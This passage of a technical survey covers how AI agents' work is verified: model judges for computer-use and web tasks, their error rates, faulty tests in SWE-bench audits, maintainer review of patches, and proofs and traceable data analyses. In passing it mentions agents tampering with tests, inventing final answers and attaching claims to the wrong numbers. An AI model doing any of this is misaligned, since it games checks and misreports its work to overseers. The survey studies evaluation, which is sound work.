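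The vision judge is also a weak baseline, because it is given only one screenshot. AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, provides a fairer test of VeriCUA's design. VeriCUA decided 45% of the cases when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted 3 of 41 failures in each condition, so deciding more cases didn't increase the number of false positives.

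A practical way to use VeriCUA is to have a person review the runs on which it abstains. On OSWorld, that person would review about 79 runs instead of 361. VeriCUA is slower than the simpler model-written program and uses more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On AndroidWorld, it took 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens per run, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the program.

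### Full and partial completion in OSWorld 2.0

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person about 1.6 hours, so an agent can do a lot of correct work without finishing. Programs assign most of the points by checking the final state. Model judges assign 11.53% of the points, for qualities such as whether an email suits its context. They never assign more than half the points on any task.

*OSWorld 2.0* gives results for several agents, some of which could take more than one action per step:

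| Agent | Actions per step | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7's full completion rate is five points higher when both can take several actions per step. Allowing several actions per step raised Opus 4.7's completion rate by more than four points but hardly changed its partial score.

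The two measures differ because a task with many parts gives an agent many chances to fail. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its average partial score is 95%, but its chance of completing the task is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one early mistake can make the agent fail several later ones. Still, completion fell as tasks got longer, and none of the models in that comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

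In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency. An agent that enters the wrong amount but fills in most of the form correctly could earn a good partial score, even though an accounts department would send the claim back.

Scores from different papers may also come from different tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108 tasks from the June release and let the agent use the command line as well as the screen. *RSIAgent* used 82 tasks from the August release. The original evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, whereas in *LongHorizon-Harness* qwen3.7-plus did the tasks and also judged its own work on the points that programs couldn't award. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the release, the number of tasks, the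 agent's tools and the judge.

### Judging live websites from screenshots

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks with tasks on live websites, rely on model judges because an evaluator can't read the database of a site like Amazon, and a prepared answer soon goes out of date when prices and stock change.

WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer and screenshots, or only the last 30 screenshots if there are too many. It isn't given the agent's actions. WebJudge, which Online-Mind2Web uses, first lists the key points of the task and then picks out the most relevant screenshots. It reads these with the full list of actions, but ignores the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

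Rosset and colleagues report that WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in its original test, with a kappa of 0.70. They measured kappas of 0.31 and 0.13 on two other sets of runs. Because kappa can differ this much between sets of runs, evaluators should test a judge on a sample of their own runs.

Judges that check only the end of a run can miss the decisive evidence. In one recording that Sun and colleagues examined, an agent had to find a nearby park and gave a plausible answer, but a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. VeriCUA detected the closer park, while two of the three other judges accepted the agent's answer.

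It also helps to save a text description of each page along with the screenshots. On recorded WebArena runs, Sun and colleagues gave VeriCUA each page's accessibility tree, which describes its buttons, links and other elements in text. The share of runs that VeriCUA could settle from evidence rose from 33% to 75%, so more of its verdicts rested on evidence that someone could check. Its accuracy stayed at 80% because it had fallen back on a first impression from the screenshots in the remaining cases.

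### The Universal Verifier step by step

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to judge recorded web tasks. One example task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

**Writing the rubric.** A model writes a list of scoring criteria from the task alone, before it sees the agent's run. For the face wash task, the agent must identify the product, find it on Amazon, and go as far as the last step before payment. The criteria should cover only what the user wanted. An earlier version of the verifier failed an agent that had found a concert and songs by the performers, because the rubric also required ticket details and links that the user hadn't requested. The agent got 5 of 9 points under that rubric, but got 5 of 6 and passed under a corrected one.

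Each criterion should also be scored separately, so that the agent doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the wrong name, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The user still received the wrong answer, so the overall outcome was a failure.

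**A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.** In the face-wash run, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for everything else, and the final one scored 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion, so those from a long checkout can't displace early ones of the magazine article.

To check the agent's claims against the evidence, the verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots as well. If the two scores conflict, the screenshots take precedence. One agent reported that a captioning system had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page the agent had read gave 2.8%.

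The **process score** is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, leaving out criteria that didn't apply. For example, the price of a window seat matters only if there is a flight. When Rosset and colleagues need a yes-or-no answer, they count 0.8 or more as a success.

The verifier goes through the run again to look for side effects, because nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. In one run, the user asked the agent to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent also added the part to a shopping cart.

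Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It should pass an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, but not one that invents a price. This verdict is separate from the process score.

Checking a run with 47 screenshots against three criteria takes about 65 calls to a model, although many can happen at the same time.

Even a correct verdict based on screenshots proves less than a new order record in a shop's database. The agent shopping for face wash stops before paying, so the screenshots can show that it brought the right product to the checkout, but not that the purchase would have gone through.

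### Error rates against human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which consists of two sets of runs by Fara-7B, Microsoft's small model for computer use. Their own annotators labelled the 140 runs in the internal set. Outside annotators from the company Browserbase labelled the other 106 runs, which came from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per run.

| Verifier and model | Internal: false positive rate | Internal: false negative rate | Outside: false positive rate | Outside: false negative rate |
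|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier accepts few failed attempts but rejects almost a third of successful ones. This makes it suitable for choosing examples to train a new model, because a bad example can do more harm than a missing one. It is less suitable for a leaderboard, because it understates how often agents succeed.

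Judging from the published figures, only about 17 of the 106 runs in the outside set succeeded. The verifier accepted about 12 of these and about seven failed runs, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed, despite its low false positive rate.

Rosset and colleagues argue that the verifier's advantage comes from its design, since upgrading the older judges to GPT-5.2 helped them only modestly. On the internal set, the upgrade mainly made WebVoyager's judge stricter, cutting its false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10 but raising its false negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44.

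The Universal Verifier's design reduced both false positives and false negatives, but its near-zero false positive rate also depended on GPT-5.2. In another experiment, the researchers ran it with GPT-4o on the internal set. Its false positive rate was 0.36, not much better than the 0.45 of WebVoyager's judge with the same model. Its false negative rate was 0.12, half that of the older judge.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that elaborate methods help most with difficult cases. On 1,019 recorded runs that people had labelled, VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single prompt to the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%. A single prompt to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7% on all the runs and 69.7% on the hardest ones. An evaluator could therefore start with one prompt to a strong model and keep the longer procedure for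 runs where the evidence is unclear.

### How the choice of judge changes a score

Rosset and colleagues rescored existing runs with the Universal Verifier and compared the results with each benchmark's own judge:

| Benchmark and agent | Success rate, benchmark's judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
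| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

On WebVoyager, the new judge halved Fara-7B's score for the same actions and widened the gap between the two agents from 16 points to 33. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, the gap shrank from 23 points to 17. A generous judge therefore inflates some agents' scores more than others, so subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct the comparison.

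Fara-7B's true success rate on WebVoyager is probably between the 37.9% given by the Universal Verifier, which is too strict, and the 74.6% given by the original judge, which is too lenient. If the verifier's error rates on the two labelled sets also held here, a standard correction would put the true rate at about 50–55%. The error rates may be different on WebVoyager, since its tasks are different.

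### Does it agree with people as well as people do?

Rosset and colleagues claim that their verifier "agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other". The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on the internal set. The first author tried 32 versions over three weeks and compared each one with the human labels for the same 140 runs. The annotators followed the same principles that were built into the verifier, such as treating unwanted side effects as failures. Good agreement on this set shows that the verifier applies these rules consistently, but it is weaker evidence that other people would judge the runs the same way.

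The internal set also contains only about 59 real failures, so even a verifier that accepted none of them could have a true false positive rate of around 5%. The results also vary by chance. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. When an AI research agent continued to refine the prompts, one version seemed clearly better, but rerunning it unchanged showed that the good result had been partly luck.

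The outside set is a better test because Rosset and colleagues didn't develop the verifier on it. But its annotators judged each run twice, first on their own and then after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The low error rates in the main results come from comparing the verifier with their second judgments.

| When the annotators judged | Kappa, verifier and people | Kappa, people with each other | Verifier's false negative rate |
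|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier's reasons | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| After seeing them | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

(The main results give the second kappa as 0.58 and the second false negative rate as 0.31, averaged over three runs of the verifier.)

The verifier agrees with annotators' independent labels less well than the annotators agree with each other, and it rejects most of the runs they labelled successful. The claim of human-level agreement holds only after annotators have seen the verifier's output, which could influence their labels. Individual annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure.

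However, the annotators may have been right to change their minds. One described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the agent's choice because it had set all the filters correctly, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. In another case, the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. People make mistakes when they review long recordings, so their first labels aren't necessarily correct.

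The experiment can't distinguish annotators who corrected a mistake from those who were merely persuaded, because they saw arguments only for the verifier's verdict. A better test would also show them plausible arguments for the opposite verdict and measure how often they accepted those. Until then, the blind labels give the fairer estimate of agreement, and the annotators' changes of mind show that some of the disagreement was human error.

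### Disputed successes in AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench is a larger collection of human labels for testing judges. It contains 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, and its annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. No model judge tested on it had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed according to the labels.

Rosset and colleagues disagree with some of those labels. One of their experts reviewed 30 runs that the annotators had marked as successful and considered eight of them failures. In one task, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It chose a mattress advertisement whose picture was a phone screenshot, and the annotators accepted it.

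The 8 out of 30, or 0.27, is the share of acceptances that were wrong, although they call it a false positive rate. With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The figure also rests on the judgment of one expert, who applied the team's own definition of success, and nobody independent has settled the eight cases.

If the expert is right, a judge that correctly rejected all eight runs would appear to have missed 27% of the labelled successes, which is close to the false negative rate of the Universal Verifier on its own tests. Evaluators who see a high false negative rate should therefore check a sample of the rejected runs against the screenshots before making the judge more lenient.

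## Checking software and rendered pages

When an agent writes software, the evaluator can run it. For most code, the verifier is a set of tests, short programs that call a function and compare its output with the expected output. Web pages, charts and slides also have to look right and respond to users, so the evaluator has to display them before checking them.

### Scoring a patch with hidden tests

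SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, which is a bug report or request on the project's GitHub page. A developer resolved it with a pull request that changed the code and added tests. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the change, but not the tests, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. The harness then runs two sets of tests on the patched code:

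1. Tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. An agent that does nothing fails these.
2. Tests that pass on the old code and should keep passing. These catch damage to features that already worked.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how that research organisation runs the benchmark. Its prompt tells agents not to modify the tests, because the harness will use the project's own tests. Without this warning, an agent might rename a function and update the tests to match, which would be reasonable in a real project but would fail here. (Deliberate tampering with tests is a separate problem, which comes up under protecting the evaluator.)

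### A wrong patch that passes and a right one that fails

One task concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. It computes a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is an answer, but the function did not return it. The issue gives the example a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17.

Suppose that the only new test is this example:

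```python
assert nthroot_mod(17 * 17, 5, 17) == 0
```

Here are two invented patches, in simplified form:

```python
# Patch A
if a == p * p:
    return 0

# Patch B
if a % p == 0:
    return 0
```

Patch A works for 17 × 17 but not for 34, which is also a multiple of 17. It still passes because the tests don't include 34. Patch B works for every multiple of p and also passes.

The benchmark's real tests have the opposite fault. They reject a patch like B even though it does what the agent was asked to do. The developer's pull request resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the issue about the missing zero. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often fixed this issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

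Tests can also depend on a name that the agent can't know. In a task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the agent has to resolve an issue about showing the types of variables in diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original developer wrote but the issue doesn't mention. If the agent chooses another name, the test file crashes before it checks anything.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

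OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to try to remove such faults. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people per task, and kept 500.

In the 2026 audit, OpenAI went back to 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 hadn't consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

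| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation, as in the Pylint task | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out, as in the SymPy task | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model tended to fail, where we expect faulty tests to be most common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

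Like Dong's audit of browser tasks, this one concentrated on failures, so it can't tell us how often wrong patches pass.

Faulty tests also favour models that were trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that hadn't could have written an equally good fix and failed the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

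### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark.

This audit started with all 731 tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

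The engineers read the issue, the tests and the developer's solution before the filter's analysis, so the analysis was less likely to influence them. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and any faults there would raise the total.

Unlike the earlier audit, this one also looked for tests that are too lenient. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. An incomplete fix can pass these tests, so the faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise or lower a score.

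A model can still pass a "broken" task. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound, but a model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed about 587. It must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests were lenient, or because it guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

OpenAI carried out both audits, and its own models are ranked on these benchmarks. An independent repeat would be useful, particularly for borderline cases where reviewers must judge what an agent could reasonably have inferred from the surrounding code.

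### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even when the tests are sound, a project's maintainers may want more than working code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review in a 2025 *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

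The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed all the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of these four also had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one didn't implement the main function correctly.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. That is a third of the time a developer took to do the whole task, so the agent's work may still have been useful. But these are rough estimates from a handful of patches, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

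The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixes several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests because it hadn't asked the agents to write any.

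Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

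Some of these patches were rejected because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, problems the tests had missed. Others were rejected for code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project's. Whether those count as failures depends on the success condition. They may be good enough for a user who only needs the bug gone, but not for a maintainer who has to work with the code for years.

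Models can also improve in ways that tests don't measure. METR found that the main change between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was better code quality. It also found that maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when it included only the leading model at each point.

METR lists other limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. Newer models might also do better.

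METR found fewer wrongly rejected patches than OpenAI's audit might suggest. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. Both results can be right, because a task with a faulty test can still receive a bad patch, and a maintainer may reject a patch that works. OpenAI had also chosen to audit the tasks where faulty tests were most likely.

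### Products that have to be displayed

Ordinary tests are poor at detecting unreadable slides or overlapping chart labels. In *Beyond NL2Code*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) review systems that write code for visual products and warn that benchmarks which only compare pictures of web pages favour appearance over function. A copied page can look right while its buttons do nothing, and a copied chart can contain the wrong data.

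*WebGen-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to build websites, separately records whether a site displays without errors, whether its buttons and forms pass a set of checks, and how a vision model rates its appearance. The vision model can detect a search box on a page, but it cannot verify that the search works.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ArtifactsBench*, combine pictures with code. Their benchmark contains 1,825 requests for small products such as games, data displays and web applications. To score an answer, the harness:

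1. extracts the code from the model's answer and runs it in a browser, in a window of fixed size;
2. takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction;
3. gives a model judge the request, the full answer, the screenshots and a checklist written for that task;
4. collects a score out of ten for each of the checklist's ten items, half of which concern what a user sees and half the code.

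To test the judge, front-end engineers scored products by six models for 280 of the requests, without seeing the judge's scores. Six products make 15 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues counted how often the judge and the engineers preferred the same product in a pair. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the evidence matters:

| Evidence given to the judge | Agreement with engineers |
|---|---|
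| Screenshots only | 74.9% |
| The model's answer only | 79.1% |
| The answer and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| The answer and several screenshots | 91.0% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The 91% applies only to Gemini, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 71.3% with several screenshots. Gemini's overall ranking of models was also 94.4% consistent with that of WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two websites.

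These figures support using the benchmark to compare models, but they don't give a false positive rate, because a judge can correctly prefer one of two products when neither works. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a few screenshots may miss faults in long interactions, such as a process with several forms.

### Operating the finished page

Other benchmarks test the interactions one at a time. In *Vision2Web* (2026), a verifier agent operates the finished website and checks each step of a prepared workflow. People examined the same steps and agreed with 218 of its 250 verdicts (87.2%). *LongWebBench* (2026), which tests long web pages, reports 89.5% agreement over 455 steps.

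Errors add up over many steps, as they do over OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints. If Vision2Web's verifier made errors independently at each step, it would judge every step of a five-step workflow correctly only about half the time. Like kappa, these agreement figures don't show whether the verifier is too lenient or too strict.

A verifier that tests an application by using it can also fail to find a feature. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *WebCraftBench*, point out that reading the code can cause the opposite error, giving credit for a feature that no user can reach. They modify each application to record which parts of its code have run, and use this record to direct the verifier to parts it hasn't tried. Their scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of applications in 85.3% of cases, over 197 sessions. Code that has never run is a useful sign that the verifier has more to explore,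 although running code doesn't prove that its result is right.

### How well models judge appearance

The evidence on appearance is more mixed. LongWebBench measures how closely the structure of a page matches a reference picture, and its automatic scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). In Vision2Web, the visual judge's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's rankings, compared with 0.78 between one person and another.

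*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks from real workplace sessions and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On 24 results judged as text, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores. On 24 judged visually, the correlation was −0.26, and the judge's average score was much lower than the human average. With so few cases, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the judge agreed with the human raters.

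However, GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's on a much larger set of visual results. Two models can therefore agree closely while one of them shows no agreement with people, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human sample.

It may be easier to tell whether a page matches a given design than whether a slide suits its audience, which is another reason to test a judge on a sample of the work it will score.

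### What a display can't show

Suppose a user asks for a chart of quarterly sales, and the agent swaps the figures for the second and third quarters. The chart has clear labels and neat bars, so a judge who sees only the picture has no reason to reject it. The verifier has to extract the plotted values and compare them with figures calculated from the source data.

This table gives some invented faults and the checks that would find them:

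| Fault | Looking at a screenshot | Operating the product | Comparing with the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlaps on a phone | Yes, if taken at that screen size | Only if it gets in the way | No |
| The "Save" button does nothing | No | Yes | No |
| One quarter is missing from the chart | Usually | No | Yes |
| Two quarters have each other's values | No | No | Yes |
| Saved data disappears when the page reloads | No | Only if the verifier reloads the page | No |

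Ouyang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use all three kinds of check in *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0*, a benchmark of 211 tasks covering slides, graphics, videos and web pages. While preparing the tasks, they recalculated the required figures from the source files, so the judge has reference facts to compare with. They inspect each website at desktop and phone screen sizes and perform the required actions. They also open files directly, because a screenshot can't show whether a table on a slide is editable or just a picture.

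They score requirements and quality separately. The requirements form m groups, and a group passes only if the product meets every requirement in it:

Requirement score = 50 × (number of groups passed) / m

A model judge then rates the content, organisation, visual design and ease of use, adding or subtracting up to 50 points. Among the nine agents tested, quality accounted for 73.4% of the gap between the highest and lowest total scores.

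An unfinished presentation can get a higher total score than a finished one. A presentation that passes three of five groups gets 30 points for requirements, and good design could add 25, for a total of 55. A plain presentation that meets every requirement gets only 50. Ouyang and colleagues publish both parts of the score, and anyone checking whether the work is finished should look at the requirement score first.

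### Proof as an alternative to tests

Tests check a program only on the inputs that someone chose. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly had to strengthen coding benchmarks after finding bugs in solutions that had passed. In the *VeriBench* benchmark, an agent receives a Python program and must write a Lean version, along with theorems about its behaviour and their proofs. Lean's kernel can then check that a theorem holds for every possible input.

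*POLCA* (2026), a paper on using language models to improve programs, prints one of the benchmark's Python programs, which squares a natural number. Its tests check that the program returns 9 for 3 and 0 for 0, and that it rejects −1 and 3.14. A faulty version that multiplied its input by 3 would pass them all, since 3 × 3 is 9 and 0 × 3 is 0.

Requiring a proof that the result equals n × n for every natural number n would rule this version out, because it returns 3 for an input of 1. No finite set of tests can rule out every faulty program. This matters most for security, because an attacker can search for an input that nobody tested.

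### The specification becomes the weak point

A proof helps only if the theorem describes what the program should do. That description is the specification, and it can be too weak. Here is the faulty program in Lean, with a theorem that is true for every input:

```lean
def prog (n : Nat) : Nat := n * 3

theorem at_least_input (n : Nat) : prog n ≥ n := by
  unfold prog
  omega
```

The theorem states that the result is never smaller than the input. This is also true of squaring, so the theorem sounds reasonable but doesn't distinguish the right program from the wrong one. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, another benchmark of verified programs, designed their specifications to avoid two related faults. A specification can allow a trivial solution. For example, if it requires only that a sorting program return a list in the right order, an empty list satisfies it. A specification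 can also reveal the implementation.

VeriBench's results suggest that agents have trouble writing good specifications. Its main test uses 176 reference files, and the table shows average results for three of the five systems:

| System | Files that Lean accepted | Stated theorems fully proved | Match with reference theorems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
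| One call to Sonnet 4.6, without tools | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |

Both coding agents got every file accepted, but left most of their theorems unproved, with `sorry` in place of a proof. What they stated also rarely matched the theorems in the reference files. Miranda and colleagues combine the three measures by multiplying them and taking the cube root:

Codex's score = (1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

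An ordinary average would be 0.45. Multiplication is stricter because one near-zero result pulls the whole score down, which makes sense when a file that compiles but proves little is not very useful.

The match figures are approximate. They come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also powers two of the systems in the table. A different model judge had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings and a rank correlation of only 0.38, but nobody calibrated Sonnet against human ratings. The reference files are also incomplete, as only about 57% of their theorems have full proofs, and an agent could state useful theorems that the reference doesn't contain. A formal version of the comparison would need the implication test described earlier, with a proof in each direction.

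*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models a specification instead of asking them to write one, and tested whether they could write a program that provably met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verified programs), 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust code) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the gap isn't purely due to the language.

In *VERINA*, an earlier Lean benchmark, writing proofs was the hardest part. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. Models have improved since then. Miranda and colleagues cite a 2026 report that Claude Code had nearly saturated CLEVER, and that researchers had found errors in benchmark specifications in the process. If proofs keep getting easier, more of the remaining risk will come from incorrect specifications.

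VeriBench's theorems are about the Lean version of a program, so they don't certify the original Python that people run. If the agent translated the program incorrectly, a valid proof could describe behaviour that the Python code doesn't have. Running both versions on the same inputs can reveal differences, but only for the inputs tested. A formal link would require a verified account of how Python behaves, or a proof that the translation preserved the program's meaning.

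Near misses, like those in the scripted trial runs, can also expose a weak specification. If a program that multiplies by 3 satisfies every theorem about the squaring program, the specification needs another theorem before anyone relies on the proof.

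## Checking data analyses through their execution records

An analysis is traceable if a reader can follow each reported number or claim back through saved outputs and code to the source data. The reader can then recompute the number and see what the agent did to the data.

Suppose a company emails a renewal reminder to 500 of its 1,000 subscribers and asks an agent whether it worked. The agent reports that 50% of the subscribers who got a reminder renewed, compared with 40% of the others. A reviewer of this invented result can establish four different things:

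| What the reviewer establishes | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code exists | A script in the agent's folder | The agent never ran it, or it crashes |
| The code ran | A log with the script's output and no errors | The report quotes an older result, or a number the agent made up |
| The code produced the reported number | A fresh run on the source data gives 50% and 40% | The script counts the wrong subscribers |
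| The method supports the conclusion | Someone who knows the data has examined the filters and the comparison | Something missing from the data, such as a discount that only one group received |

A program can check every part of a data analysis except the method. As with any other task, the agent's statement that it ran the code isn't enough to show that it did.

### Linking each claim to a computation

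Most data-analysis agents alternate between writing notes and running code, and then write an answer. The log contains everything they did, but a reader has to work out which output supports which sentence of the answer. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that makes these links as it works. It builds an evidence graph, a network that connects the source data to the variables in its code, and those variables to claims in ordinary language.

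1. The agent runs Python code. The system saves the input files and each piece of code in order, so anyone can recompute a variable by rerunning the code up to that point.
2. To turn a result into a claim, the agent calls a function named `bind`. It writes a sentence with a blank for each number and names the variable that fills the blank. The system inserts the value, and it rejects any sentence without a blank.
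3. To draw a conclusion from earlier claims, the agent calls `infer`, listing the claims it relies on and giving its reasoning.
4. The agent submits its final claims. The system extracts these claims and everything they depend on as the evidence for the answer.

In one example, a manager asks which of three warehouses to restock first. The first three columns of numbers come from the source table, and the agent calculates the other two:

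| Warehouse | Stock | Daily demand | Delivery time in days | Days until stock runs out | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 90 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The agent uses `bind` to claim that warehouse A will run out in 4 days, that this is 2 days too early, and that A has the highest risk score. It then infers that A should come first. A manager who doubts the 4-day figure can trace it back to the calculation 120 / 30.

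The graph can also cover a longer report. When the user asked for notable points in a set of 138,236 card payments, the agent took 29 turns and submitted 33 claims, each linked to the calculation behind it.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that `bind` doesn't check whether the sentence describes the number correctly. An agent could fill the blank in "Revenue grew by __%" with the growth in costs. In the warehouse example, the agent wrote the word "highest" itself, and `bind` only filled in the three risk scores.

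A variable can also hold a number that the agent typed in. In the shortened warehouse code that Jin and colleagues print, the agent types the whole source table, nine numbers, into the script. A reviewer would have to compare these numbers with the original table, because a typing error would carry through every later calculation.

### Right answers and grounded claims

Jin and colleagues measure separately whether the agent's answers are right and whether its claims have support. One of their accuracy tests uses 466 tasks from DSBench, a benchmark of realistic data-analysis work. These tasks typically require the agent to combine several large tables. A model judge compares the final answer with a reference answer, allowing for different number formats and units. It doesn't consider how the agent reached the answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct.

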